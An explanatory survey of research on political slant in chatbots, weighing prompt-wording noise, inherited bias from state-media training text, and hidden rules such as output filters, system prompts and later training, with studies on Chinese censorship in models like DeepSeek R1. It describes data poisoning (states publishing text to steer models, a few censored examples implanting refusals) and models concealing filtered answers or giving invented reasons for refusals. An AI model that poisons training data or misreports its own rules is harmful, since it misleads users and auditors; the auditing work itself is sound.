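They then dropped the multiple choice and asked for blog posts, podcast remarks and the like, still telling the model to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5's usual answer switched from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements, and Mistral's did on 23. Neither model's usual answer switched the other way on any statement. Most of the changes on economic statements moved the model to the right, and most of those on social statements moved it towards the libertarian end.

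In this last result, the format pushed answers in one direction, so the variation was systematic rather than random. An auditor who compared one model's quiz answers with another model's essays could therefore find a political gap that came entirely from the format. Using the same format for both models avoids that mistake, though the format may still push the two models by different amounts.

### Whether the marking was at fault

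Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the instability came from how earlier studies scored answers. Some studies searched the reply for an answer in a set form, so a model that gave the right answer in other words got no credit. Others compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options instead of reading its reply. Under either method, a template that changes how a model phrases its answer can appear to change what the model knows.

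They ran seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with 12 templates each. They scored the answers by the old rules where such rules existed, and again with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

The marking method made a large difference for some models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25 to 90 per cent under the old marking, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points under the old marking and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the rule-based marker could already recognise equivalent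 expressions, the old marking was about as stable as the judge. This is good evidence that bad marking had caused the instability on the other benchmarks.

The reply considerably weakens the formatting and paraphrase studies, because Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on option probabilities and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on most of their tasks. It weakens the political results much less. GPT-4 labelled the blog posts and podcast remarks by their meaning, and its labels matched human ones at least 99 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 still gave contradictory answers across wordings on 13 statements, and Mistral did so on 10.

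A model can also score 90 per cent with every template and get different questions wrong each time. When human markers checked 50 questions from each benchmark, they gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73 per cent of the questions. For the other 27 per cent, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. That share was 48 per cent for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. This variation hardly matters to someone who wants an overall score, but it matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know how a model answers questions about a particular massacre or monarch.

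Judge models are also sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models as scorers and found that rewording the instructions could change their scores. Letting the model reason first made GPT-5.1's scores steadier but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less steady, and larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive. An auditor who uses a judge should therefore reword the judge's instructions as well as the questions.

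### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their makers have since replaced both, but these models are much closer to what people use. The table gives the accuracy lost under the worst change of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
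|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Stray characters at the start or end | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Paraphrase barely affected Claude, and the six open models in the study lost at most a little over a point. GPT-5 lost more, but the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. They also warn that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier for models by tidying them. Typos, which real users make, hurt performance more than rewording did in both Claude and GPT-5. The study's main finding is that changes to the prompt can account for up to half of the variation in a model's results. That figure is an upper limit because the researchers ran each prompt only once, so it includes any random variation.

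*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) draws a far more alarming conclusion from weaker evidence. It warns that minor changes of phrasing can alter clinical advice. But its main test used 100 medical exam questions per condition and old models such as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT. Their accuracy fell from 98–99 per cent to 94–95 per cent when the sentences were reordered, a difference of four or five answers. Several of the paper's other scores measure how closely the text of a reply resembles the reference answer, and Alkaeed concedes that such scores can miss a "not". Some of the paraphrases may also change the meaning of the question. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

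A better reason for doubt comes from Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis posted in October. Sadrieh asks whether some wordings are simply bad, or whether each wording suits some questions and not others. The thesis compares two gaps. One is the gap in average score between the best and worst wording of a whole dataset. The other is the gap between the best and worst wording for each single question, averaged over the questions. If one wording were the best for every question and another were the worst for every question, the two gaps would be equal. The share of the variation that no fixed ranking of wordings can explain is

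$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap for the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap for a single question}}$$

Across 11 datasets and four models, an average of 54 per cent of the variation came from particular pairings of a wording with a question.

This is the sceptics' best answer to the matched pair. Two prompts that differ only in the country may not be equally easy for the model, because the shared wording may work well with "Chile" and badly with "Thailand". Repeating the pair a hundred times won't help, since every repetition has the same wording. However, the size of the problem in current chatbots is uncertain. The models tested had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and within the Qwen family the share fell from 66 per cent in the small model to 41 per cent in the larger one. The main score also measured word overlap with a reference answer, the kind of marking that Hua and colleagues blamed.

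Sadrieh also tried to train the sensitivity away. The usual method is to train the model on several wordings of each task. The software calculates a small correction to every parameter (the numbers that make up the model) for each wording, then averages the corrections. In one Llama model, at least two wordings produced corrections in opposite directions for 57 per cent of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total correction. Sadrieh's methods find the dominant direction for each parameter, then average only the corrections in that direction. On the two small models that had all their parameters retrained, this nearly halved the variation between wordings with little loss of accuracy. The other training methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

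If developers adopt training like this, there will be less noise, so a gap between two countries will be easier to see. But the training could also make trained-in rules hold more consistently across wordings, so paraphrasing would catch fewer of them.

### From right answers to refusals and slant

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer. A limerick about a king has none, so an auditor needs another way to measure how much wording matters. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, devised one. Take $N$ wordings of a request, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and the model's reply to each, $y_1$ to $y_N$. Then calculate how much the probability of reply $j$ changes when wording $i$ comes before it instead of wording $j$:

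$$d_{ij} = \frac{|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)|}{L_j}$$

Here $L_j$ is the length of reply $j$ in tokens, included to stop long replies from dominating. The index is the average of $d_{ij}$ over every pair of different wordings, taken in both orders. A model unaffected by wording would score zero. In eight open models, template changes had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrase usually had the largest effect on open-ended requests. Most requests in a political audit are open-ended, so auditors who rely on the small paraphrase effects in multiple-choice benchmarks may underestimate the effect of paraphrase. But the index can also rise when two replies make the same point in different words, so a high score doesn't show that the model changed its position.

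Refusals vary even when the wording stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge model sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received replies in more than one category. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5 to 12 per cent, though some of that variation came from the judge rather than the model.

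Replies wavered mostly on borderline requests. In one Llama model, 89 per cent of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies fell in the same category, while none of the requests about self-harm were. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the limits on copyright vague. Political satire is probably closer to copyright. If so, a single reply is especially unreliable for the requests that interest a political auditor.

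Preferences don't always change with the wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models to choose what to attend to first, for example an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Two judges removed faulty rewrites, leaving 262 paraphrased prompts, each run four times. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the subject (here, the dog) first. As with the benchmarks, responses to individual prompts could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

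Political slant seems less steady. For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models where they stood on each. They used five multiple-choice questions about agreement, support and similar attitudes, and two further prompts requesting a reply to the politician and a comment on the post. In 2,000 cases from Google's Gemma 3 12B that they examined closely, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched 73 per cent of the time. The reply and the comment took the same position as those answers in only 714 of the 2,000 cases (36 per cent).

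Most of this probably came from vague answers rather than reversed positions. Two people assessed the 90 responses from 30 of the disagreements. They found 22 weak or hedged positions, 10 responses that missed the post's main point and 9 that cited a lack of context, but only 3 errors by the judge. The questions also weren't true paraphrases, since a person can find a post "compatible" with their views without supporting it. Even so, an auditor who used only one of these prompts would often have recorded a political position that another prompt would not have confirmed.

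### What random variation can't explain

Sceptics have to concede that random variation is unlikely to favour the same side of a political divide every time. If chance alone separated a model's answers about two governments, some wordings would favour one government and some the other. Ten independent wordings would all favour the same government only once in 512 trials, the same odds as ten coins all landing the same way up.

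The sceptics' own evidence contains patterns of this kind. When Röttger and colleagues changed the opening question, GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved a long way across the political compass, but under all ten wordings both models stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter.

A lopsided result need not be political, though. DictaLM, an Israeli model in the study by Osman and colleagues, never opposed a post from any group, which looks more like a habit of agreeing than a political view. Comparing a model's answers on opposing sides under the same set of prompts helps tell the two apart. After the researchers discarded every case in which its answers conflicted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4 and opposed 17 of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party, but supported 42 and opposed 2 of 100 posts from the Russian opposition. A habit of agreeing would have raised support for both groups,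 and random variation would not have favored the same group across seven prompts.

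## The case that the differences come from the training text

A slant that holds up across many wordings must have a cause other than chance. That cause could be a hidden rule, but it could also be the text the model learned from. Much of the Chinese-language text about Xi Jinping comes from mainland China, where the state tells editors what to print and censors remove what it dislikes. Most of the English text about him comes from writers who faced no such controls. A model that imitates both will tend to describe Xi more favorably in Chinese, even if nobody at the company that built it ever considered how it should describe him.

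Researchers who hold this view accept that a model's answers to the same question can differ between two languages, and that the difference can be large, stable and political. They attribute it to the training text, not to a hidden rule. On their account, a government can influence a chatbot it neither owns nor regulates by controlling its country's newspapers, which become part of that text.

Media control changes the training text because censors remove some of it and governments add their own. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) describes a 2021 study of the effect of removal by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts. They trained simple language software on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopaedia that follows Chinese censorship law, and on the Chinese Wikipedia, which does not. The two versions linked very different adjectives to subjects that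 the Communist Party censors. Government additions matter most in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur.

### Official text in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) presents the fullest case for this view, in six studies. The researchers started with two collections of Chinese "state-coordinated media", one of about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and one of nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

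In the first study, the researchers looked for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. Its Chinese portion has 189 million documents. They scored pairs of documents by the five-word sequences the two had in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and counted scores of 0.2 or more as matches. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One thought 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other thought 95 per cent did.

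About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. The rate was similar for documents about football or the weather but much higher for politics, where it ranged from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the leader or institution mentioned. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the official articles. The researchers calculate that there were about 41 times as many matches as documents from the Chinese Wikipedia, but they counted the matches by shared text and the Wikipedia documents by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's text by the same method, the ratio was about 12.

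Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every official Chinese website would therefore still collect most of this text.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something very close to the rest. Five models did so for 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from other Chinese web pages, such as the disclaimers on reprinted articles.

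This is good evidence that official Chinese prose appeared many times in the models' training text. It is weaker evidence of where that prose came from, since some of the phrases are slogans that Chinese officials repeat widely, such as the call to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses". A model can also complete a slogan without adopting the opinion behind it.

### Retraining an open model

In the third study, the researchers changed the training text themselves. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that anyone can download and that had seen very little Chinese, and trained three copies of it further:

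- One copy trained on scripted news.
- Another trained on articles that the government had not scripted, from newspapers it still controlled. The researchers matched these to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
- The last trained on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, after the researchers had removed any that resembled the official articles.

Each copy received 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They then used the same 6,706 mostly English instructions to teach all the versions and the original model to answer questions.

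Every version of the model answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, each side would have won about half the time. The version retrained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news won almost 80 per cent of the comparisons.

The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After the full 64,000 training examples, the copy trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still described it as an autocratic state.

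The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. English answers also became more favourable, but less so. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China, so the training had not simply made the model more complimentary about governments in general. The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

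However, all three copies became more favourable to China, including the one trained on ordinary web pages. Censorship could explain this, because a text search can't detect complaints that have been deleted. People may also write more warmly about their own country. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics.

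### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this on GPT-3.5 with human judges. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared pairs of answers. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that both appeared in the same language and the assistants would not know which had come from the Chinese prompt. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time on 70 questions about China, compared with 52.8 per cent on 191 questions about other countries.

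Judges tended to prefer the Chinese-prompted answer on some of the 191 questions and the English-prompted answer on others. These preferences roughly cancelled out in the average, so the second figure looks like the result for a clean control topic.

The researchers then used judge models to compare answers to a larger set of 828 questions about China, Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the 144 questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable in these shares of pairs:

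| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

With 144 questions, chance alone would produce a share above about 58 per cent in only one of 40 such tests, and all four results are well above that. But they measure how often the Chinese answer was kinder, not how much kinder. A model that added one polite clause to every Chinese answer could score close to 100 per cent.

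Several of the models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese. This fits the training-text explanation better than the hidden-rule one, because Chinese state media write favorably about both countries, while an American company has no obvious reason to instruct its chatbot to describe Kim Jong Un more favorably only in Chinese.

The fifth study used real questions about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT users and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Answers to prompts in Chinese were again more favourable.

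The researchers chose the language of each prompt and held the question constant, so these audits can show that the change of language, including any shift of meaning in translation, caused the answers to differ. But the researchers could not alter the models' training, so the audits can't identify which feature of it made language matter.

### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that each contain at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers. This excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, in which text from many governments mixes. The result does not depend on China, which was not one of the 37.

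The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The models tended to be more favourable to countries with less press freedom when asked in the national language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers either differed little between the languages or were slightly more favourable in English.

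This result is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from the others in many ways, including how much text their people put online and how openly they criticise anyone in writing. The researchers ruled out one simple alternative, that models give more flattering answers about every country in certain languages. When they asked about the United States and China instead, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although the languages of less free countries still produced somewhat more favourable answers about China. The pattern also held with five other measures of media freedom.

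Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies taken together, although each result alone might have a more innocent explanation.

### Newer models and missing refusals

The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the audit on then-current models. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered the same 828 questions in Chinese and English. A panel of six judge models compared the answers, so the result depends less on any one judge. All nine models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

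In the original audit, a refusal went to the judge like any other reply and usually lost to a proper answer. In the update, the researchers also dropped any question that the model had refused in either language. This removed 23.8 per cent of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Such a choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions in both languages, and the judges find the Chinese answer more favourable in 48 of those 80 pairs, or 60 per cent. It refuses the other 20 in one language only. If refusals count as losses, the Chinese side wins 68 of 100 when the refusals are in English but only 48 when they are in Chinese, and in the second case the language gap seems to vanish. Dropping the 20 questions gives 60 per cent in both cases.

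Dropping refusals is sensible when measuring the tone of the answers, because a refusal to discuss a leader isn't an unfavourable opinion of that leader. But a hidden rule may work by making the model refuse, in which case dropping refusals removes the questions the rule affected. It also leaves a different set of questions for each model, which makes the models harder to compare.

The effect of excluding refusals on the China results depends on which questions the models refused. Many refusals cited a policy of non-interference and concerned leaders of other countries, so the exclusions may have affected the comparison countries more than China. The researchers published their code with an option to include the refusals.

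### One language in two scripts

Comparing Chinese with English is imperfect because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Ahmed and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing the Simplified characters used in mainland China with the Traditional characters that Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use. A prompt can keep the same words and grammar in both scripts, but the model receives different character codes and may associate them with different bodies of text.

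The researchers gave seven Western models prompts of the form "Tell me about [subject]", repeating each one ten times in each script. The 1,147 sensitive subjects included keywords from Chinese blocklists and the names of political prisoners. The controls were 491 ordinary nouns. In another version, the researchers wrote the prompt in English and asked for a reply in one script or the other.

When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

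To measure such differences, the researchers built CensorshipDetector, a program that classifies Chinese text as censored or uncensored. They trained it on 587,819 Baidu Baike articles and on the Chinese Wikipedia, then tested it on news. It labelled 93 per cent of 3,007 state media articles as censored and 87 per cent of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the New York Times as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91 per cent. The program may partly detect house style rather than censorship, but its accuracy on news shows that it learned more than how to tell two encyclopaedias apart.

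The paper also compares how often models refused, how opinionated their replies were, and how closely the replies linked each subject to positive and negative adjectives. It reports evidence of censorship bias in every model, but its p-values are more mixed. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant result on each measure.

| Measure | Chinese prompts, sensitive subjects | Chinese prompts, control nouns | English prompts, sensitive subjects | English prompts, control nouns |
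|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Strength of opinion | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| CensorshipDetector | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Links to adjectives | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Of the 56 tests on sensitive subjects, 32 were significant, but so were 21 of the 56 on ordinary nouns, where chance would produce about three. The two scripts clearly differ for reasons unrelated to censorship. The sensitive set also had more than twice as many subjects, which made it easier for a difference of the same size to reach significance.

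The refusals are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the researchers counted significant differences in either direction. When they prompted in Chinese, five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, which are used in the freer places. Sexual terms drew the most refusals, which points to ordinary safety training rather than Chinese censorship.

The clearest support comes from CensorshipDetector's results for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. With Chinese prompts, their Simplified replies on sensitive subjects resembled censored text significantly more often than their Traditional ones did, but there was no such difference for ordinary nouns. The Claude models showed the opposite pattern, as the program classified almost none of their Simplified replies as censored but a substantial share of their Traditional ones.

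### How far the retraining experiment reaches

In the retraining experiment, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B no rule and never rewarded it for praising Beijing, yet it became more favourable to China after training on Chinese news, especially scripted news. An auditor who didn't know the model's history would find a stable, political language gap and could easily suspect a hidden instruction. A language gap alone therefore can't prove that a model has a hidden rule.

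The experiment does not prove that the same process caused the gap in GPT-4o or Claude. The scripted-news copy's extra training used only official articles, whereas only 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match such articles, or up to 24 per cent of those on certain political subjects. Llama had also been trained on little other Chinese text that might have diluted their effect. The articles came near the end of its training, when text tends to influence models more, whereas commercial models are trained on such text mixed in with everything else.

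Later training also matters. When the researchers replaced the English instructions in the final step with Chinese translations, the news articles had a smaller effect. Commercial developers do much more of this training, in many languages. It could weaken a slant from the original text, or introduce a new one if the people who rate Chinese answers have different expectations from those who rate English ones. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a company's location influences its training data, choice of languages and moderation policies all at once, and that outsiders can hardly tell these influences apart.

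For the American models, the training text is a more plausible explanation than a rule. The 2026 update found the language gap in models from four American companies. It is unlikely that each company secretly decided to favor Beijing only in Chinese, but they probably all train on text from the same web. The explanation is less complete for Chinese models. Pan and Xu found that refusals differed more between Chinese and non-Chinese models than between languages, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has only a small language gap because it is strongly pro-China in English too.

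Waight and colleagues point out that a company could translate every question into one language without users seeing it. The language gap would then disappear, but the model would still have learned from the same official text.

### Whether a slant nobody chose is a policy

A slant learned from state media can be as stable as a hidden policy and as little known to users, but the developer did not choose it. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the Nature paper, says the findings don't show that AI companies meant to please these governments or that governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind.

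Chinese propaganda officials did choose the words, though, and they chose them to change what people think. A chatbot that repeats their scripts helps to do that. If a user receives the official line as if it were neutral information, it may not matter much that the officials wrote it for newspaper readers.

Whether the slant comes from training text or a hidden policy matters to an auditor, because calling it a hidden policy accuses the developer of a decision it may never have made. The remedy also differs. A developer can delete an instruction from a system prompt, but official phrases have spread across thousands of unrelated websites, and their influence is hard to remove from a trained model without making the model worse. The same process works for institutions that few people would call propagandists. In a smaller test on vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that text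 from public health authorities also influences models' answers.

The best label for this kind of influence is therefore inherited bias, as long as nobody at the company acts on it. That can change once the company knows about the bias. A developer that measures the gap and leaves it alone because fixing it is expensive may be negligent, but it has no rule about China. If it leaves the gap alone to please Beijing, it has adopted a policy, even though the model hasn't changed.

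Governments might also start publishing text to influence the models. Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far, but warn that states now have a reason to make it deliberate. State media are well placed to do this because they often publish without a paywall, while newspapers such as the New York Times are suing to keep their work out of training data. If a ministry published millions of articles to change what chatbots say about it, the resulting slant would be deliberate and undisclosed. It would be a hidden policy, though not in the usual sense, because the ministry would have created it and the developer might not know about it.

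## The case that answers alone cannot identify a rule

A model that praises the Chinese government in Chinese may have learned to do so from state newspapers, or its developer may have trained it to. People who hold the fourth view think auditors face this uncertainty in almost every case. They argue that very different causes can produce the same answer, so answers alone can't show which cause was at work. To say that a company has a rule, an auditor needs evidence from inside the system or from the company itself.

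Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories equally well. People who make this argument can accept that the name of a country changed an answer by more than the noise floor. They don't accept that this shows the company ordered the model to treat the requests differently.

### One refusal, three mechanisms

Suppose a user asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it replies that it can't answer. At least three mechanisms could have produced that reply.

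| Mechanism | How it produces the refusal | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate program finds "Tiananmen" in the question and returns a stock reply; the model never receives the question | A filter message in the data that the service sends to the browser |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions tell the model to decline the subject | The text of the system prompt |
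| Later training | The developer rewarded refusals on the subject, so a refusal is now the most probable reply | The same refusal when an outsider runs the model without the filter or system prompt |

Asking again doesn't help much. For two mechanisms $A$ and $B$ and an observation $E$, probability theory gives the odds between them as

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

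If both mechanisms make the refusal equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the refusal doesn't change the odds. A hundred identical refusals don't change them either.

Paraphrases can sometimes distinguish a simple keyword filter from a trained refusal. But a filter that uses a small language model can recognise synonyms, so paraphrases no longer distinguish it from a trained refusal. The auditor needs an observation that is likely under one mechanism and very unlikely under the others.

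### Filters in the network traffic

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a February 2026 network security conference paper, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues found such observations in network traffic. In March 2025 they put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic between each company's server and their browser. This traffic contains more than the page displays.

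When DeepSeek's filter stopped a question, the server sent a message labelled "content-filter", but the user saw only an ordinary-looking refusal with no warning. The researchers needed to see the network traffic to distinguish this refusal from one the model had written itself.

All five services filtered both questions and answers, and three could also block after a web search, before the model began its reply. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 question-and-language combinations at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. In one case Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping as China's leader, but the user saw a notice citing a connection problem and possibly inappropriate output.

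The filters on questions were very consistent, and in four of the services they stopped the same questions in all five runs. The filters on answers were less consistent, stopping 349 queries at least once but only 29 of those every time. An output filter reacts to what the model writes, which varies slightly from run to run. But DeepSeek's filter reliably stopped "Who is the leader of China?" because a correct answer almost has to contain Xi's name.

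A fixed rule can produce results that look random. An auditor who got two answers and three refusals would probably suspect noise, although the filter may have applied the same rule to five different drafts. Nor can the auditor use consistency to tell the filter's refusals from the models' own, which also appeared in only about three runs out of five.

The traffic also weakens some explanations based on training text. Qwen's input filter stopped two of three English questions about disputed sovereignty before they reached the model, but the service usually answered the same two questions in Chinese. The model's training text therefore doesn't explain why the two went unanswered in English.

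### Text that vanishes

Users can occasionally see an output filter act without decrypting anything. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes asking DeepSeek, in Spanish, on the night of 17 November, whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek displayed its reasoning, found 29 search results and opened five pages. It began to summarise them and noted that the internet regulator's clean-up campaigns target "extreme feminism". Then all of this disappeared and one line replaced it: "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

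A language model cannot erase text that has already reached the screen, so other software must have removed it. In the odds formula, this observation therefore counts heavily against later training as the only cause. The Lab put six questions to nine models in two languages that night and saw text disappear twice. This sample is far too small to show how often it happens, but a single clear case shows that something outside the model can withdraw an answer. Ablove and colleagues had seen answers disappear in the same way on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, along with the filter messages that explained it.

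It is harder to tell why the filter acted. In the March 2025 tests, excluding questions stopped at the start, DeepSeek answered 88 per cent of the time when it skipped the web search and 22 per cent when it completed one. Foreign news reports may have added forbidden words to the draft, or DeepSeek may have searched mostly on subjects that would have triggered the filter anyway. Traffic shows where the block happened, but not what is on the word list or who put it there.

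### The same model without the service

DeepSeek has published the weights of its reasoning model R1, so outsiders can run it on their own machines without the company's filters and with any system prompt. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues report in *R1dacted* (2025) that R1's political refusals persist under these conditions. DeepSeek's online filter therefore can't be the only cause.

They gathered the questions for their main collection of 10,030 English prompts from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on this set is 100 per cent by design. In a more informative second test, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and its lowest rate was two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward.

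R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the censored replies, it left the reasoning empty and went straight to a stock statement in China's favour or, in under 3 per cent of cases, a refusal. Models learn to reason before answering during later training, and R1 most likely learned to skip that step on certain subjects at that stage too. Training on newspapers could lead a model to repeat the official line on Taiwan, but it is unlikely to make the model stop reasoning.

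DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4 per cent of the same prompts. This also suggests that something changed after V3, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had failed on. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3 per cent.

Naseh and colleagues then tried to create the behaviour themselves. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and some of the effect spread to other sensitive subjects. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell.

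Such a small number of examples could get into a model's training data by accident. A developer who trains on another company's output might copy a restriction without choosing it, though DeepSeek's smaller models show that this doesn't always happen. Running the weights locally can show that a restriction is in the model itself, but not that anyone put it there deliberately.

### Reasoning compared with answers

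R1's visible reasoning can also be compared with its final answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's programming interface to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed. Twelve requests produced an error message or a blank. In another 72 cases, about 11 per cent, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. None of the 20 control topics, such as the Maui wildfires and the Nobel Prize in Physics, produced either result.

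Twenty controls are too few to support a strong conclusion. If answers on ordinary subjects also lost their topic words 11 per cent of the time, a set of 20 would still show no cases about one time in ten. The control prompts also left out the phrase "in China", so they differed from the other prompts in country as well as in sensitivity.

The researchers tried to estimate what R1 would have output without interference by giving its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and having V3 generate the answers. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective" appeared in many of V3's answers but not in R1's. This is weak evidence of suppression because R1 generates its reasoning and answer in a single run, and V3 is a different model whose wording would differ somewhat even on a harmless subject. V3 also has its own restrictions.

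On historical topics, the reasoning and the answer agreed closely, yet about a quarter of these prompts met some form of censorship. Qiu and colleagues suggest that both may have strayed from the question because of a filter in the underlying model, biased training data, or both. If the reasoning is slanted in the same way as the answer, comparing the two won't reveal the slant.

The two studies of R1 also disagree. Qiu and colleagues found relevant reasoning for nearly every topic, whereas Naseh and colleagues found none in the censored replies. Qiu and colleagues attribute the other study's higher censorship rate to its use of smaller models, but the smaller models hardly censored anything. A more likely explanation is that Naseh and colleagues selected prompts that R1 censored, asked direct questions and counted stock praise as censorship.

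### Asking the model why

If an auditor asks a chatbot why it refused, the reply is weak evidence, because the model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, by choosing likely words. The system prompt is part of the text it works from, so it can sometimes repeat an instruction accurately, but it can also invent one. It has no list of the rules that training left in its weights and no access to the settings of a separate filter.

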